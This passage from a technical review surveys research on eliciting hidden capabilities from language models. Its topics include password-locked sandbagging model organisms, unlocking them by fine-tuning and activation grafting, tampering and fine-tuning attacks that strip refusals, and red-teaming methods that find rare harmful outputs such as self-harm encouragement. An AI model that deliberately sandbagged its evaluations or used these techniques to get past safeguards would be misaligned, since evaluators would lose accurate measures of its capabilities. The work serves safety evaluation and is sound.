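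Fine-tuning was much more effective. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a letter carries much less information than a whole program. The models regained nearly all of their hidden performance on every task except bug explanation. That shortfall may have come from the demonstrations, because the locked model had learned to explain bugs by a different method that worked better than imitation.

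The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its full ability, even with hundreds of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

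### How far unlocking spreads

Training on one kind of problem often improved performance on others. In mathematics, demonstrations from a single branch or difficulty level recovered as much performance as demonstrations from all of them. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, training it on one also improved the other. This also happened when each domain had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, the results depended on the subject.

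This could help evaluators who have good answers for only some of the tasks they care about. But when Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on a domain that had never been locked, the model recovered little of its locked performance in other domains. A model that withheld only its dangerous skills might be hard to unlock for the same reason. Evaluators could easily write demonstrations of harmless tasks, but the model would already do those well, and more training on them might not affect the skills it withheld.

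### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues also considered evaluators who can recognise a good answer but cannot write one, the situation property-guided generation is meant for. In one method, expert iteration, the model attempts many problems, a checker marks the answers, and the model trains on the best ones before trying again. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and bug explanation, as long as the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from.

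When correct answers were too rare, the checker had almost nothing to reward. Reinforcement learning worked less well on mathematics than on the other tasks when the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that was very bad at mathematics. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of poor answers, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Guided generation faces the same difficulty, because it also needs successes, or at least partial outputs that can be identified as promising with a good forecast. Training on mediocre demonstrations before or alongside reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps.

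A real hidden capability could be harder to unlock. The locked models had just been trained to produce the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to recover, and even their weak answers were attempts to imitate strong ones. In a separate experiment with very small models and a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into the original training instead of adding it afterward. Unlocking those models took two to four times as many demonstrations, though the total was still small.

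### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on two kinds of model organism. One was the standard password-locked model. The other was trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it would otherwise produce an unwanted output. A password still revealed the capability, but the circuit-broken model resisted elicitation better than the standard one.

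| Task | Prompting | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Recovered the capability of both kinds of model | Failed | Compared as the alternative |
| Writing code | Failed on the circuit-broken model | Failed on the circuit-broken model | The only method that worked on the circuit-broken model |

Combining techniques seemed to improve the results, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it. Steering failed in their study, which is evidence against one form of property-guided generation, although later experiments with other models and steering methods have revised that conclusion. Hofstätter and colleagues didn't test reweighting or sequential Monte Carlo on their models.

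The difference between the tasks suggests that a method's success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of how well it will work on longer tasks. A model only has to favour the right letter once to answer a multiple-choice question, but it has to make hundreds of good choices in a row to write a program. A method that nudges the model in roughly the right direction may not keep it on track for that long.

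### Changing the model gives a more cautious estimate

Testers also can't try every prompt. There are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so testers can't rule out that an untried one would reveal more. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose testing language models the way engineers test structures, under heavier loads than they expect them to carry. For a model, this means changing its weights or activations directly. If a capability stays hidden even then, prompts are less likely to bring it out.

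They tested the idea on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove a capability. Here the capability was knowledge of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They attacked each version with five prompting methods and six methods that altered the model. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 versions. AISI then contributed a private prompting attack, which most of the team could not see, to stand in for unpublished techniques. Fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65.

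Prompting sometimes recovered far less than altering the model did. The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. Unlearning with representation rerouting, a form of circuit-breaking, reduced this to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompting attack raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that altered the model raised it to 66%.

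Hofstätter and colleagues had more success with prompts on circuit-broken models, perhaps because their models still had to respond to a password, guaranteeing that at least one prompt would reveal the capability. Unlearned models have no such password. A tester doesn't know which of these cases a real model resembles.

The evidence that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate is still empirical. A prompting attack did better than fine-tuning on a few of the 65 models, all derived from a single 8-billion-parameter model. Che and colleagues also warn that prompts and changes to the model may work through different mechanisms. Still, prompting and tampering results together predicted the worst prompting attack better than prompting results alone, with the correlation rising from 0.77 to 0.83 for four predictors. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defences into a shared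 toolkit that measures harmful compliance and general ability after an attack.

### A worst-case test before a release

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish in 2025. Anyone who downloaded it could train it further, so testing only the released version would have missed part of the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of an adversary with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing power. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In Redwood Research's terms, this was human-bounding elicitation, because the team estimated what other people could get out of the model.

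In biology, scores rose substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and could search the web more effectively. On one set of free-response questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version did better than human experts. The trained version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. A single before-and-after score would not have separated the effects of willingness and tools from skill.

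Training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing the web rarely helped with them. The team's other methods, including training on a stronger model's successful solutions, added no more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time poorly or giving up too soon.

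The trained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests and on every cyber test. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk threshold, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds simple, so a later adversary could do better. They also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models without giving those models the same training, so the other models may be stronger than their scores indicate. The study gives a reasonable estimate of what people could do with gpt-oss in 2025, but its finding of low cyber risk does not apply to newer models, which are much more capable in cybersecurity.

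### Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or teach one?

The main objection to fine-tuning is that a model might pass a test because the training taught it the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues treat a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they exclude prompts that supply the skill themselves. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, for example, but it can't include a French–English dictionary, and training data can supply a skill just as the dictionary would.

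Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each either elicit capabilities or create them. The distinction depends on what the model could practically produce before training, given a limited budget for sampling and search. Training elicits a capability when it makes those outputs more common, and creates one when it makes new outputs practical to produce.

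Their analysis also shows why elicitation can look like creation. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, a rare answer *a* overtakes a common answer *b* when

*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) > β ln(*p*(*b*)/*p*(*a*)).

Here *r* is the reward, *p* is the original probability and β is the strength of the penalty. In the earlier puzzle, the model declined with probability 0.9 and answered correctly with probability 0.001. The natural logarithm of their ratio is about 6.8, so with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for declining, the right answer becomes more likely than declining once β falls below about 0.147. Near that point, a small change in β can make a skill seem to appear suddenly, even though the model could already produce the answer.

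However, what a model can produce in practice depends on how many attempts the evaluator can make. An answer that appears once in 10,000 attempts is practical to find with a million attempts but not with a hundred. The boundary between revealing a capability and teaching it therefore shifts with the evaluator's resources.

The amount a model has to learn gives another clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure it as

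EDL = Σ (ℓ*ᵢ* − *L*).

For each training example *i*, ℓ*ᵢ* measures how badly the model predicts the answer just before it trains on that example. *L* is the trained model's average error on new examples. If both are in bits, the sum of ℓ*ᵢ* − *L* over all training examples estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the data.

Suppose a model's error starts at 2 bits per answer and ends at 0.1. If the first example alone brings it down to 0.1, the error above that final level adds up to 1.9 bits over the course of training. If the error falls steadily over a thousand examples, it adds up to about 950 bits. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but in the first, training looks much more like it revealed something the model already had.

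Experiments support this use of the measure. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already has the capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap it studied, even though so few parameters can hardly store a complex new skill.

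Some training falls between revealing knowledge and teaching it. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model learning the identifier codes of medical terms. The model learned a code faster if it already had a weak association between the term and the code. Training of this kind strengthens an association the model already has.

If a model learns a task quickly, that is good evidence that it already had the capability, but slow learning is weaker evidence that it lacked it. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of examples to unlock MMLU performance that they had hidden themselves, and locks built in during the original training took longer to undo. Donoway and colleagues' measure also depends on the training method, so an inefficient method could make a skill the model already had look newly learned.

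Most of the recovery in the unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested is unlikely to be new learning. A single training step raised the biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods, and the original model was known to have the biology knowledge before unlearning.

The objection's importance depends on the threat. If attackers can train the model themselves, a skill they can teach it with little training is dangerous whether or not the model already had it. Wallace and colleagues included such training for this reason. If users can only type prompts, or if the worry is what the model might do on its own, fine-tuning may overstate the danger. An overestimate can still be a valid upper bound, but it may lead a company to restrict a model that poses little risk.

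### When good answers don't exist

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable for tasks beyond human skill, because evaluators have no good answers for the model to imitate. Fine-tuning on weaker demonstrations recovers part of a capability, and demonstrations from one area can bring out a capability in another, but neither result guarantees that evaluators will see the best the model can do.

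Capability-specific fine-tuning also has a practical drawback. Redwood Research notes that it requires training a model for each dangerous task, while developers can reuse one helpful-only model to test many capabilities.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers instead of examples of good ones, and it worked on password-locked models that already succeeded sometimes. The hardest case is a model that has the capability but almost never shows it, on a task for which nobody can write a good answer. Ordinary sampling then rarely produces a success to reward, and supervised fine-tuning has no good examples to use. Guided generation has the most room to improve on existing methods in this case, if it can reach those rare successes in fewer attempts.

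## Can guided generation find rare behaviour that ordinary sampling misses?

Guided generation can make some rare outputs common, and much of the evidence comes from studies of harmful answers that a model normally refuses to give. Researchers can check these results with ordinary sampling, because small open-weight models take little enough compute to sample thousands of times. Some studies estimate how often a model misbehaves, while others look for examples of misbehaviour. A method can be very good at finding examples and still give a poor estimate of how common they are.

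### Ten thousand answers instead of one

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they first generated one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. They then drew 10,000 random answers from the model's own probabilities, and a judge scored each one for harm.

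| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would give four of these models an almost perfect score. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests after that. The last column is also sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on about 63% of requests.

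Rare answers matter when a model is widely used. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, note that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so behaviour that appears in one in a million responses could occur thousands of times a day.

### Importance sampling

Drawing ten thousand samples per request takes a lot of compute and would still probably miss an answer with a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling can estimate small probabilities from far fewer samples. It draws samples from an altered model, called the proposal, that shows the behaviour more often, and then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Angell and colleagues create the proposal by steering the target model's activations so that the model refuses less.

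Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of an output *s* in the target model and *q*(*s*) its probability in the proposal. Let *h*(*s*) be 1 if the judge calls the output harmful and 0 if not. From *n* samples of the proposal, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*sᵢ*)/*q*(*sᵢ*)] *h*(*sᵢ*).

A sample's weight is *p*/*q*, its probability in the target model divided by its probability in the steered one. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the target model and 0.2 in the steered one. About 100 of 500 steered samples would then contain it. Each counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of a hit, so together they count as 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct probability of 0.0001. With 500 ordinary samples, the expected number of hits is also 0.05, but about 95% of the time there would be none, and the estimate would be zero. A single hit would give an estimate of 0.002, which is 20 times too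 high.

The ideal proposal is the guided distribution that Zhao and colleagues try to approximate. Every sample from it would be harmful and have the same weight, *Z*, so one sample would give the exact answer. In practice, researchers use an approximation of it.

The estimate is sound only if the proposal can produce every harmful output that the target model can. The researcher must also be able to calculate the probability of each sampled output under both models, which text-only access does not allow. The judge must recognise the behaviour reliably, and the importance weights must not vary too much.

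The last of these conditions is the hardest to meet. Suppose the harmful behaviour takes two forms, each with a probability of 0.00005 in the target model. Steering raises one of them to 0.2 but lowers the other to one in a million. Almost every set of 500 samples would contain only the first form and give an estimate of 0.00005, half the true value. About once in 2,000 sets, the second form would appear with a weight of 50 and push the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but an evaluator who runs only one set will probably underestimate the risk. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage and points out that it can ruin an estimate even when steering makes the behaviour more frequent.

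Long outputs make the problem worse because an output's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the steered model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the target model does, the whole output is about 17,000 times as likely under steering. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by blending the steered model's probabilities with the target model's, or by having the steered model write only the opening, since the tokens that the target model then writes don't change the weight. Blending also ensures that any output the target model can produce remains possible.

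Researchers often check the weights by calculating the effective sample size,

(Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²,

where *w* is the weight of each harmful sample. A hundred equal weights give an effective sample size of 100, while one weight that dwarfs the others gives a value close to 1. But the check covers only outputs that appeared. In the example with two forms of harmful behaviour, most sets would have an effective sample size of about 100 and look healthy, although they had missed half of the risk.

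### How much sampling does steering save?

Angell and colleagues found that estimates from 1,000 steered samples per request generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match brute force, and it could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 with 500 samples. The researchers also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

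The brute-force estimates are rough for rare answers. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give an estimated probability of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The researchers also left out of this comparison any request for which brute force had found no harmful answers, so it doesn't test importance sampling in the cases where it would be most useful.

Another experiment gives some independent support. The researchers had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the probability of harm for every version. Rewording alone could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from less than one in a million to 0.19. The researchers then checked the estimates by drawing 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 requests.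 Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests, but to 61% when the researchers used the rewording with the highest estimated risk.

A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues address this by combining estimates for many requests. If *F*(τ) is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is

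1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of requests exceed the threshold, 300 new requests have about a 95% chance of including at least one that does. The researchers used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and did so fairly well. But both groups came from the same collection, and real users may ask quite different things.

### Do the estimates hold up?

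Later researchers had less success with steered estimates. Liu and colleagues tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples, alongside sequential Monte Carlo with twist functions and their own method, weighted ensemble. The table gives the average estimate over five runs for three categories of harmful request. The reference values come from 10,000 ordinary samples.

| Category | Reference | Steering | Sequential Monte Carlo | Weighted ensemble |
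|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 1.18% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 0.79% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0% | 0.31% |

Steering did poorly in this test, but it hardly took effect. For disinformation, 2.3% of the steered samples were harmful, about the same as in the unmodified model. The behaviour was also too common for guidance to help much. By a rough calculation, five runs of ordinary sampling with the same budget would have typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28% in the three categories, no worse overall than any of the guided methods. The test shows that steering can fail on a small budget, but it doesn't measure how well importance sampling works when steering succeeds.

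Liu and colleagues' other experiment involved a much rarer event, a toxic children's story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. With both steering and sequential Monte Carlo, about 45% of samples were toxic, more than 30,000 times the ordinary rate. Both methods were therefore very good at finding examples, but their probability estimates were much less reliable. Averaged over 40 runs, steering was off by 35% and sequential Monte Carlo by 11%, and more than a tenth of runs with each method gave an estimate of zero. The spread between runs was larger than the average estimate for every method, including weighted ensemble.

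Weighted ensemble needs no steered model. The target model writes normally, but the procedure pauses it at intervals and groups the partial outputs by how they seem likely to develop. Each group then gets about the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight. If a promising group contains one partial story with a weight of 0.01, the procedure might continue it in ten copies with a weight of 0.001 each. The estimate is right on average whatever the grouping, but bad groups make it imprecise. When the researchers assigned groups at random, 91% of runs found no toxic stories. The best versions that grouped stories by the model's activations early on and by the toxicity score later gave average estimates within 5% of the reference.

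Weighted ensemble also works better when evaluators later change their definition of harm. Liu and colleagues collected samples with a strict toxicity threshold and then reused them to estimate the probability of milder toxicity. Estimates from steering and sequential Monte Carlo were about 60% too low, because these methods had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. Estimates from the better versions of weighted ensemble were off by no more than about 2%.

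Guided generation is difficult to start when the event is rarer still. Yang and colleagues object that both steering and twist functions rely on examples of the rare event, which may be as hard to find as the event itself. This is less of a problem for refusals, because Angell and colleagues worked out how to steer the model from requests alone, although they still used harmful answers to tune the method. It could be a serious problem for a skill that nobody has seen the model show.

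Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal with a score that rises as the model gets closer to the event, so they don't need an example. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, all with independent reference values. For the events that depended on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities below one in ten million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the reference, on average. That may be accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But the models had only 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and a score is much easier to write for the appearance of a token than for progress on a dangerous task.

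The best estimator also depends on which errors matter most. In Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, less biased methods generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Common scoring rules also fail when an estimate is exactly zero, so the paper proposes one that gives such estimates a large but finite penalty. The experiments used very small models and single-token events, but safety testers face the same choice, because an estimate of zero for a dangerous behaviour can do far more harm than one that is ten times too high.

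### Looking for examples

Developers often need an example of bad behaviour more than its probability, because they can study the example and train the model not to repeat it. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) looks for examples by adding guidance to BLOOM, an open-source auditing tool. BLOOM starts from a short description of a behaviour. An auditor model generates scenarios where the behaviour might occur, runs a conversation with the target model in each, and scores how strongly the target shows the behaviour.

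BLOOM-WILT guides both sides of the conversation. The auditor revises its strategy in response to earlier scores. On the target's side, the method combines the model's ordinary token probabilities with its probabilities when asked to show the behaviour, and favours tokens that are plausible under both. This is similar to DExperts, except that the target model serves as its own expert, so the method needs no extra training and the expert is as capable as the model under test.

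Skapars and Manino tried the method on four models with roughly 4 billion parameters and eight behaviours, including political bias, encouraging self-harm, dangerous medical advice, strategic deception and, as a harmless control, bringing up goblins for no reason. Each combination of model and behaviour had 100 three-turn scenarios. With the same computing budget, BLOOM-WILT outscored repeated sampling with ordinary BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations.

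The researchers compared the parts of the method on one model, Qwen3.5-4B, and one behaviour, encouraging self-harm. Repeated sampling gave an average score of 51%. Revising the auditor's strategy raised it to 66%, guiding the target's output to 99.5%, and doing both to 100%. These percentages measure how strongly the selected conversations showed the behaviour, not how often it would occur in normal use.

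Guidance also changed how models compared. On three behaviours, including self-harm, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B under ordinary BLOOM, but the two did equally badly under BLOOM-WILT.

In a separate test of single replies, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary samples it took to match the score of one guided sample. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour, with a median of 48.5. Ordinary sampling matched the guided score in every case, so guidance reduced the number of samples needed but did not reach scores that ordinary sampling could not. The number needed was also hard to predict from the scores. Two behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B had similar gaps between guided and ordinary scores, but one needed 63 samples and the other 898.

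The replies that ordinary sampling eventually found differed from the guided ones, and guidance did not make them especially likely. The method therefore favours some forms of a behaviour over others, much as steering did in the under-coverage example. That matters little to a developer who wants one good example, but the guided scores are not estimates of how common the behaviour is.

Skapars and Manino list several limits. The method needs the target's token probabilities, so it doesn't work with text-only access. It also depends on the model showing the behaviour when asked. Gemma-4-E4B sometimes refused, which may be why its score for self-harm never rose above 50%. The models were small. The auditor can test only scenarios it can come up with, and these can be artificial enough for a capable model to detect that it is being tested. The same kind of judge selected the best conversations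 and scored them.

### Guiding the prompt instead

Steering may produce outputs that no user could get by typing a prompt. Searching for prompts avoids this problem, because the target model answers normally and anyone can reuse a successful prompt. It also usually requires less access to the model.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models to write prompts that draw a chosen answer from another model. An investigator first learns to take an answer and write a prompt that could have produced it. Further training rewards the prompts that make the chosen answer most likely. The investigators obtained harmful answers from Llama-3.1 8B for every request in part of a standard benchmark, and from the larger Llama-3.3 70B for 98% of them. They also made a model state falsehoods 85% of the time.

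Some investigators learned to put the wanted text in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. Li and colleagues responded by penalising strategies that an investigator had already found, which led to more varied prompts. A prompt that supplies the answer would be worthless in a capability evaluation. If the goal is a property rather than an exact text, the method first generates an answer with that property and then searches for a prompt that makes the target model produce it. An investigator that can't write a good answer to a dangerous task may therefore have trouble finding out whether the target model can.

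In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of ordinary questions that often bring out bad behaviour. For example, a model was far more likely to describe AI as humanity's future ruler if the question was in Chinese, concerned the future of technology and asked for a list. A filter steers the search away from questions that openly ask for bad behaviour, so the results are likely to resemble what real users might type. They tested seven models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.1, against 12 principles of good conduct. Both search methods found worse categories than random sampling in every setting they tried.

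Finding a prompt that triggers bad behaviour doesn't show how often users will type something like it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of severe responses to prompts drawn from a distribution fixed in advance. The method searches for increasingly severe responses through a series of thresholds. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the probability of passing four is 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers, using only the models' text. But a program generates the prompts from random numbers, so Eshra and colleagues caution against treating the results as rates in real use.

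In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply similar thresholds to a mixed population of ordinary users and attackers. Their best estimates of how often attackers would succeed differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

### Willingness and skill

All of these studies measure behaviour, and none tests whether a model is good at a dangerous task. The StrongREJECT judge rates how specific and useful an answer looks to someone with bad intentions, but nobody tests whether the advice works. Angell and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B are therefore strong evidence that its refusals are unreliable, but only weak evidence that its advice would work.

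How much guidance helps depends on why a model rarely succeeds. Imagine two models that each solve a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts. One refuses 9,998 times and solves the task in one of the two remaining attempts. The other always tries and is nearly always wrong. Steering away from refusal could raise the first model's success rate to about 50%, but it would hardly help the second. Guidance could help the second model only by favouring correct answers, which requires a classifier that can recognise progress on the task. The studies of harmful answers mostly concern models like the first, and companies can already learn much of what such a model can do by testing a helpful-only version.

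Dangerous tasks can also require much longer outputs than those in these experiments. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that do not reason before they reply. They describe extending importance sampling to longer conversations by multiplying the weights from every turn, but in a simulated cyberattack with thousands of steps, that product could vary enormously.

None of these studies compares classifier-guided generation with prompting and fine-tuning on a dangerous-capability benchmark. Skapars and Manino compared guided outputs with guided prompts on an equal budget, but they measured behaviour rather than capability and left out fine-tuning. Hofstätter and colleagues included fine-tuning, but their only form of guidance was activation steering, and they tested only model organisms. The efficiency gains in the studies of harmful answers may therefore not carry over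 to tests of dangerous capabilities.

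## Can steering recover a capability that a model withholds?

Researchers have tested activation steering on models with hidden capabilities more than any other kind of guidance, and the early results were poor. Steering failed in Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments, where fine-tuning worked. In 2026, other researchers changed the steering operation and matched fine-tuning on most of the password-locked models they tried. But they worked out how to steer each model by first recording its activations while it was not holding back. An evaluator who suspects an unknown model of sandbagging may have no such recording.

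### Overwriting a value instead of adding to it

The new method is reference-grafting, which Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, introduced in August 2026. As in ordinary steering, a direction *v* comes from the difference between two averages, here of the model's activations while it answers honestly (for example, because the password is in the prompt) and while it sandbags. Every activation *h* has a position along that direction, a single number called its coordinate. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount to this coordinate, whereas grafting replaces it with the honest value *t*:

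*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *h*·*v*)*v*.

Here *v* has length 1, *h*·*v* is the current coordinate, and *t* is the average coordinate in the honest state. The edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It uses the same *t* for every question, so it cannot give the model the answer to any particular one.

The size of the change matters because the lock has a threshold. In a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was −28 when the model sandbagged and +68 when it had the password. Le and colleagues moved it from one value to the other in small steps. Accuracy hardly changed at first, rose steeply about 61% of the way (near +31), and then levelled off. Adding 40 to the coordinate would bring it only to +12, so the model would still sandbag. Setting the coordinate to zero, another common technique, also falls short of the threshold and recovered only about a third of this model's hidden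 performance on average.

According to Le and colleagues, the threshold explains why earlier steering failed. This is plausible, but they measured the threshold closely on only one model, and adding a vector of the right size should also cross it. Grafting has the practical advantage of getting the right size from the honest recording.

### Where grafting works

The main experiment used eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Le and colleagues password-locked each one on grade-school science questions. They then grafted at a few layers, choosing those that brought the model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones. The table shows the percentage of the gap between locked and honest performance that grafting recovered on new questions. Values slightly above 100% mean the grafted model did a little better than the honest one.

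| Model organism | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple choice | 94% to 101% |
| Two password-locked Mistral models released by Hofstätter and colleagues | 94% and 99% |
| A password-locked Gemma model from the same release | 44% |
| Three password-locked models specialised in code, writing programs | 92% to 105% |
| A password-locked general model, writing programs | 39% |
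| Three models trained by reinforcement learning to sandbag when told they are under evaluation, multiple choice | 95% to 101% |
| A circuit-broken model, multiple choice | −11% |

Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% on the first eleven models. Grafting along a random direction recovered almost nothing, and grafting the real direction did not reduce accuracy when the password was given. The choice of layers also mattered. On three password-locked models, grafting at randomly chosen layers recovered 74% to 82%. On Llama-3-8B, grafting at every candidate layer recovered only 45%, probably because so many edits disrupted the rest of the calculation.

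Le and colleagues got a weak result on the Gemma model that Hofstätter and colleagues had locked, but recovered 99% of the gap in a Gemma model of the same size that they locked themselves. The difference therefore probably comes from how Hofstätter and colleagues trained the lock, or from the questions they used, and not from the model. Success on locks that experimenters built themselves may be a poor guide to success on locks that somebody else built.

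Circuit-breaking almost completely prevented grafting from recovering the capability, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% in this test. On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting recovered 89% of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. That measure greatly overestimated what steering had recovered. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% counting only coherent answers.

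Longer outputs were also a problem in another experiment. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate set of models to sandbag while writing freely instead of choosing a letter. In three of four training runs, no graft that kept the text fluent recovered the capability.

### Why editing a single layer can be enough

In a companion study, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, the same three researchers (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) propose that the early layers of a locked model build up a signal to sandbag along one direction, and that a later layer uses this signal when the model settles on an answer. Later layers restore the signal if a graft comes too early, and removing the signal no longer helps once the model has settled on a wrong answer. A single graft should therefore work only after the last layer that adds to the signal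 and before the model starts to settle on an answer.

The test used 48 model organisms built from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some sandbagged because they were prompted to, and others because of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit-breaking. Excluding the circuit-broken models, a graft at one layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 cases, with a median of 96%.

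The researchers could also roughly predict the best layer for grafting without grafting anything, because the layer where the signal grew most correlated with the layer where grafting worked best (*r* = 0.84). Predictions of the window's exact limits are less reliable. In one Llama model, the signal grew most at layer 15 and the answer began to form near layer 22, but grafting worked from layer 11 to layer 19.

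Some of the failures fit the explanation. In one Qwen model, the signal was still growing when the answer began to form, so grafting at one layer recovered 44%, while grafting at every candidate layer recovered 95%. In one Mistral model, the signal grew and the answer formed over the same spread of layers, and even grafting at all of them recovered only 16%. Circuit-breaking is a more extreme case. It trains each middle layer to rewrite the model's whole internal state whenever the password is absent, and single-layer grafting recovered a median of 2%.

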